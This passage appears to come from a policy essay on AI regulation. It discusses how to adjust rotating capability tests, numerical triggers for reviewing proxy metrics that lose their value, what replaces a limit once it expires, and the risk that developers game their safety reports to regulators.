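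Rotating tests makes scores harder to compare over time, because texts differ in difficulty. The regulator can adjust for this by testing saved older models on both the old and new texts. If three of these models average 0.02 higher on the new text, the regulator can raise a limit of 0.75 to 0.77. This correction is an estimate, and it becomes less reliable if the newest models differ a lot from the saved ones.

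### Reviewing a proxy that stops working

Gasser and his co-authors, writing in Issues in Science and Technology, list several signs that a metric is losing its value. Scores may suddenly reach the maximum, the strongest models may all get similar results, test material may turn up in training data, or better scores may stop matching results in real use. A review clause could turn some of these signs into numerical triggers, for example by requiring a review whenever a capability index rises by at least 10 points while perplexity changes by less than 0.01. On Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's progress from GPT-4o to o3 would have triggered that review.

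If a metric expires under the sunset clause they recommend, the rule has to specify what replaces it. If the limit disappeared, developers, who hold much of the data needed for the review, would benefit from delaying it. If the old limit stayed in force, the regulator would have little reason to hurry, and developers might spend years following a limit that was no longer meaningful. Amodei's waiting period could serve as the replacement. It would be crude, but an inspector could enforce it by checking logs while the regulator looked for a better metric.

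Risk reports can also become less informative, even though they contain more than a number. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and maintains its Responsible Scaling Policy separately. He doubts that a law could specify a report that would be hard for a determined company to game. A reviewer could compare what a developer tells the regulator with what it uses for its own decisions. For example, if OpenAI stopped relying internally on the perplexity figure that Pachocki published, a regulator should ask why.
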